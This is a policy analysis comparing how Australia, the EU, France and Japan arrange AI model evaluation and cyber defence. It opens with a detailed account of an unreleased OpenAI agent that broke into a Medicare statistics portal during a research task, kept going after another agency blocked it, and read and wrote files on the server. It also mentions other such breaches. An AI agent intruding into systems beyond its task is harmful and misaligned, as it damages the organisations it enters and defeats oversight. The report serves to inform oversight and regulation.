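The American testing rules, and the bill that would make them compulsory, deal with models that a company is preparing to release. In June 2026, OpenAI was still testing a model internally when one of its agents got into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Australian government learned of the breach 12 weeks later, from an email to a public inbox.

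### Who was responsible for what

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is both the country's signals intelligence agency and its cyber agency. Its Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations and issues warnings, much as the NCSC does from inside GCHQ. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warned on 22 June that AI could make assumptions about cyber risk outdated within months. Nobody in the government knew at the time that OpenAI's agent had broken into the Medicare portal three days earlier.

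The Department of Home Affairs sets security policy for federal agencies. Its minister, Tony Burke, is also Minister for Cyber Security, according to the department's *Securing our future*. The government created the post of National Cyber Security Coordinator in 2023 to coordinate the response to major cyber incidents.

Each agency is responsible for its own systems. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, a policy advisory from Home Affairs, requires government bodies to ensure they are "appropriately protected" against the risks that frontier AI increases. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* lists accountable authorities, the people in charge of each agency, among the advisory's intended readers. The head of Services Australia was therefore responsible for the risk of a break-in at the Medicare portal,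 as a hospital's chief executive would be under the British plan of January 2026.

The Australian AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government announced it in November 2025 to monitor and test new AI technology. It is unclear whether the institute's remit in 2026 extended to investigating what a foreign company's unreleased model had done. The department's *Keep Australians safe* sets out the government's plan to handle major AI incidents through existing arrangements, including its general crisis management framework.

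CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* reported that the government added an Office of AI in July 2026 to oversee its proposed national AI standards. The office is in the prime minister's department. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's AI complacency* mocked the idea of a new office "bringing coordination for everyone" while AI was creating vulnerabilities in real time. The office was set up too late to prevent the June breach, but the response in September did need coordination.

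### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent ran on a model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, and failed. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and gained access at some point between about 4 am and 5 am on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

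OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and had obtained a list of files. It had also created a small test file on the server and read it back, so it could change the server as well as read from it. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

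The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. That seems fair, but the portal did not hold individuals' records. The same behaviour on a system that processes Medicare claims could have been far more serious.

In September, TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* named three other systems that might have been affected: those of the health statistics institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. By the hearing on 6 October, the total was at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The increase may include a hack that OpenAI had reported to New South Wales the week before. It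 is unclear whether the agents reached non-public data on all of them.

### Fourteen weeks from breach to announcement

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
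| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency informs ASD |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |
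| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI was unaware of the breach for almost eight weeks. It then took another month to tell Services Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

The government was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email because its staff checked the inbox once a day. The Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived and about four days after ASD did.

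The wording of the email may explain part of this delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for vulnerability reports and described a "security vulnerability", although it also said that its model had already used it. Services Australia's chief information security officer then told senior colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The agency had grounds to alert the Coordinator before it finished checking the flaw, because the email came from the company whose agent had broken in. If a stranger had sent the tip, it would have been sensible to check first that the flaw existed.

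Albanese announced the breach while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Information Age reported that government staff had worried that OpenAI would disclose it before they were ready. The agency first told of the breach therefore left the announcement to the prime minister. This suited an incident involving a foreign company, but probably wouldn't suit one in which citizens needed to protect themselves quickly.

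### Why the government missed it

Services Australia was responsible for detecting intruders on its portal. Its security operations centre worked around the clock, so the early hour does not obviously explain why it missed this one. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email. The agency may have monitored a statistics website less closely than systems with patient records, which would be a reasonable use of limited staff.

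In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", and that the agency was poorly placed to keep services running or recover them after a major attack, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to ten recommendations. The audit is two years older than the breach, and its criticism of recovery plans does not explain why nobody noticed the agent.

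Albanese promised an investigation into the failure to detect the breach. His department ran the resulting "rapid review" with the Coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. These bodies had the necessary knowledge, but several were reviewing their own conduct. On 10 November the government published the review's recommendations but kept its findings private, so the public still does not know why the portal's defences missed the agent.

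OpenAI found the breach while searching its own records for cases similar to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The search covered billions of training and test runs. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day on the search. Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website.

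These searches suggest that a developer can sometimes find an intrusion that the victim has missed, because the developer has a record of what the agent did. A duty to report incidents would therefore achieve little unless companies also had to check their logs for them.

### Who could judge the model

The AI Safety Institute was the natural body to assess why the agent had kept going after the health statistics institute blocked it. But the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only when the prime minister's office did, and OpenAI held the model and the logs. Testing one of OpenAI's public models would have been a poor substitute, since the agent had fewer safeguards than those models. The AI Safety Institute contributed to the rapid review, but published accounts do not describe it examining the model.

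ASD could help establish what had happened on the server, including which files the agent opened. That evidence would not show whether the agent had recognised a limit and ignored it, or how often the same model behaved this way in other tests. The public has had to rely largely on OpenAI for those answers. Kwon told the hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". If he was right, the portal was easier to enter than it should have been, but an independent evaluator would need the logs to check his claim.

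### Plenty of contacts at OpenAI

The Australian government had already been in contact with OpenAI. In May 2025 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was arranging for two of its officials to meet Kwon. That August, industry department officials were emailing OpenAI about the announcement of its new Australian office, according to correspondence released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* prepared the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, for a meeting with Kwon the following month. As minister for government services, Gallagher later tabled the emails about the breach.

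Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had already found the breach but did not formally report it until about a week later. It is not publicly known whether Altman knew of the breach when they met.

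Kwon said his staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That explanation is plausible, and it also fits the contacts the government had. The documented meetings with ministers and senior officials mostly concerned investment and projects, and the security inbox was meant for outside researchers. Neither suited a company reporting that its own agent had attacked the government.

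After learning of the breach, Prime Minister Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Altman. A prime minister can get a chief executive's attention, but he cannot be the routine contact for every incident involving a stray AI agent. OpenAI has since said it will notify victims before it fully understands an incident and then send regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. In the case it reported to New South Wales, it gave notice within 48 hours. This is much faster than the earlier delay of a month, but prompt notice still depends on the company keeping its promise.

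### No known duty to report

No Australian law is known to have required OpenAI to report the breach. CNA noted that existing law requires certain critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents, but this duty applies to the organisation under attack. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions", and supported a compulsory scheme because it would set clear expectations. The British debate about placing reporting duties on "victims" concerned the same gap.

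A rule requiring developers to report incidents within three days of discovering them would have brought the notice forward by nearly four weeks, from 10 September to about 15 August. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach or the government's own nine-day delay.

It was also unclear whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken. HeadTopics later wrote that the agent had broken no current law. But the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so neither the police nor a court had examined the question.

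Intent is one likely difficulty, because a law written for human hackers may require someone to have intended the intrusion, and OpenAI said it never meant its agent to enter the portal. Burke wanted to remove any defence that a company "didn't know the computer was loaded".

### The government's response in November

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small website that tracks such incidents, quotes several of them. Under one, the government would "consider" compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Under another, it would explore protections for companies that disclose incidents or near misses, modelled on existing rules that limit how agencies can use information about cyber attacks. These protections could encourage early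 reports, but they would weaken any penalties if they went too far.

The review also asked the Attorney-General's Department to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a company developed a model that behaved harmfully and had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions without having to show that anyone intended the harm. In November the offence was still only an option, although some press reports described it as settled.

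Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently. The government was considering requiring developers to allow such evaluations, report incidents quickly and maintain security throughout development. The security requirement is the most relevant to the Medicare breach because it could cover a model that a company never releases. National standards with a proper method of notification were due by the end of 2026, and the legislation was due in 2027.

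No existing body is known to have gained or lost a major responsibility by early December. It was unclear whether the new regulator would take over the AI Safety Institute, use its tests or build a separate team. Australia has few AI evaluators, so the two bodies could compete for the same staff.

A bipartisan parliamentary committee chaired by the Labor MP Jo Briskey had been running its own inquiry since August. In early advice on 12 October, it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such an expert might have told the government about the Medicare breach in August, when OpenAI found it.

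The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This would give the government some bargaining power over companies that want to build there. It would not bind a company that trained its models elsewhere, even if its agents could reach Australian websites.

The committee made 46 recommendations in November, but those that drew the most attention were on topics such as payment for creators and power for data centres. *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), a digest by the Australian strategic think tank ASPI, reported that the government was expected to publish draft AI laws early in 2027.

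### Defending Australian systems with AI

Australia had no publicly known equivalent of the British hackathons by early December 2026, and so no published count of flaws that AI had found or helped to fix in federal systems. ASD may use such tools in secret. ASD's only well-documented use of AI was to help compile its annual threat report, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

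In May the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had written that AI could significantly improve cyber security but could also open new routes for attackers, for example if a tool had too much access or acted automatically without safeguards. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, Home Affairs had told agencies that they did not need the most advanced models "to stay protected" and had directed them to the Essential Eight, the Directorate's list of basic protections.

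This advice is sound for an agency that has not installed last year's patches. GC3's experience in Britain also suggested that teams could do useful work without the most restricted models. But basic measures mainly deal with known weaknesses, and Services Australia probably did not know about the flaw in its portal, since it had to confirm the flaw after OpenAI reported it. An AI scan might have found the flaw first, although nobody has published evidence that it would have.

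OpenAI offered Australian government and industry bodies technical help and credits for its cyber defence tools after the breach, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reported. The help could be valuable to agencies with small security teams, but they would have to decide how much of their code and network data to show the company whose agent had just entered a government system without permission.

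## The European Union, France and Japan: three other ways to place the evaluators

In November 2026 Australia was still considering whether to make AI companies report incidents. The European Union already required developers of the most capable models to do so, and since 2 August it had been able to fine developers that break its rules. France brings its evaluators together with its cyber agency in a network called INESIA. Japan runs its evaluation institute from an agency that also does cyber security work.

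### Three bodies in the European Union

One EU body supervises AI developers, and two others deal with cyber security.

| Body | Legal basis | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | AI Act (2024) | Enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models |
| ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency | Cybersecurity Act (2019) | Advises member states and EU institutions |
| CERT-EU | Regulation on the cyber security of EU institutions (2023) | Helps institutions such as the Commission and the Parliament prevent and handle attacks |

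The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the technology department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Evaluators and AI policy officials therefore share a department, as they did in Britain until the government abolished DSIT. None of the three bodies is responsible for a national ministry's computers, so if an attacker breaks into the French tax office, the French government has to deal with it.

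### From a request to an evaluation

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They must also protect the models and the physical infrastructure that holds them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

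The duty to protect a model matters to governments because someone who stole the model could use it to attack them. A company could break the law by keeping its model on a badly protected server, even if its public chatbot refused every request for hacking help.

Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to European Commission guidance. They also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and those that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice send it a safety framework and a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the code.

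Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request a developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer first. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and, according to the wording reproduced by Better Regulation, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request the source code or access through the developer's programming interface, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

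Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop people from using a model to write attack software. The AI Office asks for the test records and finds that the company tested only in English. The company refuses to test in other languages, so the office gets access to the model and tests it in German and Polish. If the safeguards fail, the Commission can tell the company to fix them and, in a serious case, to take the model off the European market in the meantime.

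The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Britain's AISI, by contrast, cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. But European developers do not need a licence before a launch either, and an evaluation that starts with a request for documents may well finish after the model is on sale. Models already on the market in August 2025 also have extra time to comply.

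The AI Office may have too few people to use its powers often. In a reply before August 2026, the Commission said 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does not have to write legal decisions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the companies the office supervises also want to hire them.

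### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

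Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. The set that went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia dealt with copyright and training data, not dangerous models. These companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance.

The other set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not imply wrongdoing by the company.

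Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, the Act lets a company ignore a simple request but not answer it falsely. Under the stricter rules for general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a developer that does not answer. Virkkunen had said before August that requests would become mandatory.

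It is unclear whether the AI Office had also evaluated a model under Article 92 by early December. The requests are good evidence that the Commission will use its powers to ask questions, but they do not show how well it can test a model.

The duty to report incidents may already have had some effect. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' attacks on other companies before the public knew. The Commission could not fine anyone until two days after that article, so the companies either took the duty seriously or expected questions later. Australia learned of the Medicare breach much more slowly, but OpenAI had not yet discovered that breach in July. A report to the Commission also does not warn the organisation whose systems an agent has broken into.

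### Access for testing and access for defence

The AI Office can use Articles 91 and 92 to check whether a developer follows the law and to investigate systemic risks. Its right to examine a model does not let the EU's defenders use that model, so CERT-EU would need the developer's agreement or a commercial contract to run it over the European Parliament's code.

In May 2026 the Commission could not yet demand access for either purpose. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, but the Commission had not decided who would use it. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, a spokesman named the AI Office, ENISA and DG CONNECT as possible users but gave no details of how they would keep the model secure. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times without obtaining access to Mythos.

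Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, Agence Europe reported. ENISA mainly advises, so it could use the model to learn what attackers will soon be able to do and to improve its guidance. It is unclear whether ENISA accepted, whether anyone used Mythos to search the EU's own systems for flaws, or whether CERT-EU used other frontier models for this in 2026.

The public can't easily tell whether the AI Office shares its findings with ENISA and CERT-EU. ENISA already supports DG CONNECT and its cyber security unit, so the office has an obvious way to pass on a warning. Confidentiality is the likely obstacle, because developers give the office details of unreleased models and might be less frank if they expected many other officials to read them. But a useful warning could leave out most of those details. If CERT-EU knew that a new model could break into a certain type of mail server, it could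 prepare without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Each EU institution is responsible for repairing its own systems and for the risks to them. CERT-EU can issue a call for action, which urges institutions to take emergency measures by a certain date. This is weaker than a CISA directive, which is binding. If the Parliament's engineers thought a repair would disrupt a vote, they could delay the repair and explain why.

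### France: a network with the cyber agency inside

The French government announced INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, on 31 January 2025. In spite of its name, INESIA is a network with no legal existence of its own. It joins four bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cyber agency
- Inria, a research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
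- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators.

According to ActuIA, a French site on AI, ANSSI helped create the network. Two parts of government steer it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for business.

ANSSI dates from 2009 and works under the SGDSN. Its nickname is the "cyber firefighter" of France, according to the record of a hearing with its director, Vincent Strubel, at the Assemblée nationale. ANSSI is not part of an intelligence service, and other French bodies are responsible for attacks on foreign networks, so it has less reason than Britain's GCHQ to keep a vulnerability secret for later use.

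The same secretariat therefore oversees the cyber agency and helps to set the evaluators' priorities. If the SGDSN wants ANSSI's specialists to stop testing a model and help a ministry under attack, it can decide this without negotiations between ministers. In Britain, AISI and the Government Cyber Unit have not shared a department since July 2026. ANSSI can also directly use what it learns from tests, because it both tests models and defends against attacks.

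A network has drawbacks, though. For a project like AISI's Zero Energy range, INESIA would need ANSSI staff who know how attackers work, Inria's researchers and probably LNE's measurement experts. These people have different employers and other work, and a serious attack on a hospital could pull ANSSI's staff off the project halfway through. The economy ministry might also want the network to concentrate on helping French companies, while the SGDSN might want it to provide information about threats.

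Public budget figures do not show how much France spends on this work. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, put the SGDSN's funding for 2026 at €318 million, an increase of €23 million. That sum also pays for the rest of ANSSI's work and for other services, including the operator of some of the state's information systems.

INESIA has no power to demand access to a model. France, like every other EU country, depends on the AI Office for that, even when the developer is French. If ANSSI suspected that a new Mistral model was unusually good at breaking into networks, it could ask Mistral for access or wait until the model went on sale. Only the Commission could fine Mistral for refusing to let officials evaluate the model.

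France also works with evaluators abroad through a ten-member international network that Britain coordinates and that includes Japan and the EU. In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, in which France took part. AISI led the work on cyber security, and Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive data. The participants mainly wanted to compare methods, so the exercise is more useful to people who design tests than to a ministry choosing a model.

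Each French ministry is responsible for its own systems and has to arrange repairs, with advice and emergency help from ANSSI. It is unclear whether ANSSI or the ministries used frontier models to search government code in 2026, or which models they could get. INESIA's work is evidence that France tests AI, but not that it uses AI to defend its ministries.

### Japan: an institute inside a technology agency

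The Japanese government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. Its secretariat is inside IPA, a public agency that answers to the industry ministry and to the Digital Agency, the ministry for government technology. IPA's English name was the Information-technology Promotion Agency until June 2026, when it became the Innovation Platform Agency. The IPA presentation *大量パッチ時代の脆弱性対応* (Kawaguchi [川口], 2026) lists security as one of the agency's three main areas of work.

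Twelve ministries and agencies take part in J-AISI, along with five research and technical organisations. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy on AI safety. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, who is also a senior data executive at the insurance group Sompo, chairs a committee that assesses projects. An overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its role as supporting public and private work on safe AI. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, and one of its three teams deals with security.

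J-AISI's position comes from government strategy rather than from a law that gives it powers over companies. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no fines and relies on companies' cooperation. Like Britain's AISI, J-AISI therefore depends on developers' goodwill, but it has to satisfy far more ministries.

The National Cybersecurity Office, a section of the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the prime minister, takes part in J-AISI. The government created the office in July 2025 from an older cyber security centre. It coordinates cyber policy under a 2014 law, and laws passed in 2025 gave it wider duties. The prime minister chairs the headquarters that sets cyber strategy, and every cabinet minister is a member, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *サイバーセキュリティ政策の動向*.

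So the evaluators work in a technical agency, while the people who direct the defence of government systems work beside the prime minister. Project YATA-Shield, a package of measures the government published on 18 May 2026, gives the clearest account of how they are supposed to work together. @IT's *Claude Mythosの登場に危機感 政府が新防衛構想「Project YATA-Shield」を始動* (2026) describes the following division of work.

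| Task | Responsible |
|---|---|
| Evaluate how well frontier models can attack and how people could misuse them | J-AISI |
| Press government bodies to follow basic security rules and prepare their systems for AI-discovered flaws | National Cybersecurity Office and Digital Agency |
| Encourage software companies to build safer products and issue patches sooner | Industry ministry and National Cybersecurity Office |
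| Consider AI tools for police and military cyber defence | Police agency, defence ministry and National Cybersecurity Office |

J-AISI was also to provide technical support for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, according to a summary in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*. Under the package, the heads of government bodies are asked to take charge of their organisations' security, and the National Cybersecurity Office audits their work. As in Britain, central government sets standards and each organisation has to fix most of its own vulnerabilities.

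The two bodies were to begin with banks. Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, said they would "thoroughly support" the financial regulator, according to Adnkronos' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"*. He described the financial industry as especially prone to attack. Banks are also a sensible place to try out cooperation because they can afford to act on the advice. A small public agency with old software will need more help.

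Computer Weekly reported that on 19 June the government released a draft revision of its AI plan that would give J-AISI a larger role in testing advanced models. J-AISI would need more specialists for this and might compete for them with IPA's other security work.

Sharing an agency should make it easier to move people between evaluation and security work. But IPA has taken on several new duties since 2024, including the J-AISI secretariat and work on national cyber security. In *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*, the IPA executive Matano (俣野, 2026) warned that a growing organisation splits into silos unless it deliberately connects its parts. Housing J-AISI in IPA therefore does not guarantee that the evaluators talk to the security staff.

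### Japan pays for AI checks of government systems

Japan obtained access to Mythos in 2026, and its National Cybersecurity Office planned to work with companies on the necessary fixes, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*. The government did not say whether companies outside finance had access. Kadomatsu, a senior official at the office, said in July that the government was leading efforts to find and fix flaws with frontier models, and that he wanted to avoid relying on one company or model, according to @IT's *攻撃元に政府が「アクセス・無害化」 AI時代に変わる日本のサイバー安全保障*. Using several suppliers' models would help if one supplier withdrew its model, but would help less if all the models were American and the United States restricted exports.

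On 6 November the cabinet approved about ¥10 billion in emergency money for cyber security. Of this, ¥2.04 billion was to bring forward AI vulnerability checks of systems at government and related bodies. Another ¥3.8 billion was for the Digital Agency to strengthen important shared systems, including an identity-checking service, and about ¥4.1 billion was for police equipment and similar needs. The digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, defended the checks by pointing to the PHP flaw OpenAI's AI had found, according to Mynavi News' *政府、AIによる脆弱性チェックに20.4億円 サイバー攻撃対策を強化* (2026).

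Japan's commitment to use AI on government systems is thus better documented than anything comparable in France or the EU institutions. It is still unclear which models the government used, how many flaws they found and how many the responsible bodies fixed. A budget shows only what the government intends to do, and Japan has no known equivalent of the 407 findings from the British hackathons.

The industry minister, Akazawa, said on 23 October that IPA would set up a team of "white-hat" hackers in November to find weaknesses by running mock attacks with advanced AI. He later said the team was not meant for active cyber defence, according to 日本時事新聞's *経産相、IPAにホワイトハッカーチームを11月中に設置へ AIで模擬攻撃し弱点探す* (2026). Active defence, which the 2025 laws allow, can include entering an attacker's computer to disable it. It is unclear whether the team started on time or whose systems it would test first. If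 it works on government systems, the agency that houses Japan's model testers will also be attacking real networks with permission, and J-AISI could quickly learn where its tests differ from practice.

The recent break-ins that led to the emergency funding had more ordinary causes. The National Cybersecurity Office examined a series of attacks on Japanese companies and found many cases of badly secured apps and websites, missing patches and software that its makers no longer supported. An AI check might catch some of these problems, but an up-to-date list of software would catch the unsupported products for much less money. The ¥2.04 billion is better spent on finding unknown flaws in code the government wrote itself, provided its engineers have time to fix them.

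## Arguments about where model testing and cyber defence should sit

Japan, Britain and the EU house their model testers in very different kinds of organisation. In the United States, Commerce Department officials and national security aides in the Trump administration disagreed sharply in May 2026 over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that one person described the contest as a "knife fight".

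Advocates have proposed placing model testing and cyber defence in an intelligence or cyber agency, a science or standards body, the centre of government, or an independent body with its own legal protection. A government can assign the two functions to different bodies, since a good reason for having an intelligence agency test models may not justify having it defend a benefits website.

### Inside an intelligence or cyber agency

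Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the most capable hacking tools. He argued that the agency had the government's best computing talent (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). In *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, Uren (2026) argued that the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, should have models from every American developer because nobody can predict which company will build the best hacking model next.

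Operational experience matters most when testers have to interpret a result. AISI's early ranges, for example, could not show whether a security team would have stopped the attack. People who break into defended networks professionally can judge that better than most academics, and they know of unpublished attacks.

Himes argued for access but also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that some national security officials went further, arguing that intelligence agencies, rather than civilian standards bodies, should evaluate models. An intelligence agency can supply hard tests and expert staff without controlling the whole evaluation.

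The main objection to giving this work to the NSA is that the agency also carries out cyberattacks. According to New York Times reporting cited by DiMolfetta, the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Such uses could make developers wary. Anthropic had already refused to relax its limits on certain military uses, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic made separate arrangements with the NSA, so a developer's distrust of a defence department does not always end its cooperation with intelligence agencies.

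### What happened to cyber agencies in Britain and Germany

Britain had a similar argument about cyber defence a decade ago. The NCSC opened in October 2016 inside GCHQ, absorbing GCHQ's information security arm and CERT-UK, an incident team from the Cabinet Office. Sceptics doubted that companies would tell a spy agency about their weaknesses.

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, answered a related criticism in 2018. He said that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would still hunt for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them (Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*). Levy was defending his own employer, but he was right that making defenders independent does not stop anyone else from attacking. A separate agency could still have a say if the law gave it a role in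 these decisions.

Many organisations report attacks to the NCSC even though it is part of GCHQ, so the sceptics' fear that this link would deter reporting has not clearly come true. However, nobody knows how many other organisations were attacked and did not report it.

Germany put its cyber agency, the BSI, outside the intelligence services but under the interior ministry. That ministry also oversees the federal criminal police and the domestic intelligence service, which can use software flaws to read suspects' messages. Critics feared that the BSI might have to keep quiet about a flaw the police wanted to use. The coalition that took office in December 2021 promised a more independent BSI and said the state would not buy flaws or leave them open. When the coalition collapsed in November 2024, the ministry still supervised the BSI. The German case suggests that putting a cyber agency outside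 the intelligence services achieves less if the same minister supervises both the agency and the services that want to use software flaws.

### How Britain and the United States decide whether to disclose a flaw

GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds. It decides which ones to disclose through its Equities Process, which involves three groups. A technical panel brings together experts from across the intelligence agencies. An Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, adds people from other departments when it needs them. A committee led by the NCSC's chief executive checks whether the process works properly, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*.

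The British process starts by assuming that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. GCHQ may keep a flaw secret if doing so has a "clear and overriding" national security benefit (IPCO's *The Equities Process*). Levy gave another possible reason: disclosure could make the product's users less safe (ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*). GCHQ is supposed to review each flaw it keeps secret within 12 months.

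The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers, inspects the process. This oversight began at the request of GCHQ's director and has had a legal basis since December 2022. The Commissioner's inspectors first visited in 2019 and recommended changes to how GCHQ made the decisions. The inspections provide outside scrutiny, but the people who make the decisions still come mainly from the intelligence community.

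The American version, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, involves more departments. The White House explained in 2017 that officials weigh telling the supplier about a flaw against temporarily keeping it secret for national security or law enforcement. The Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments tend to favour disclosure, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. Those departments are responsible for banks, businesses and civilian networks, so they have more to lose from an unpatched flaw than from missed intelligence.

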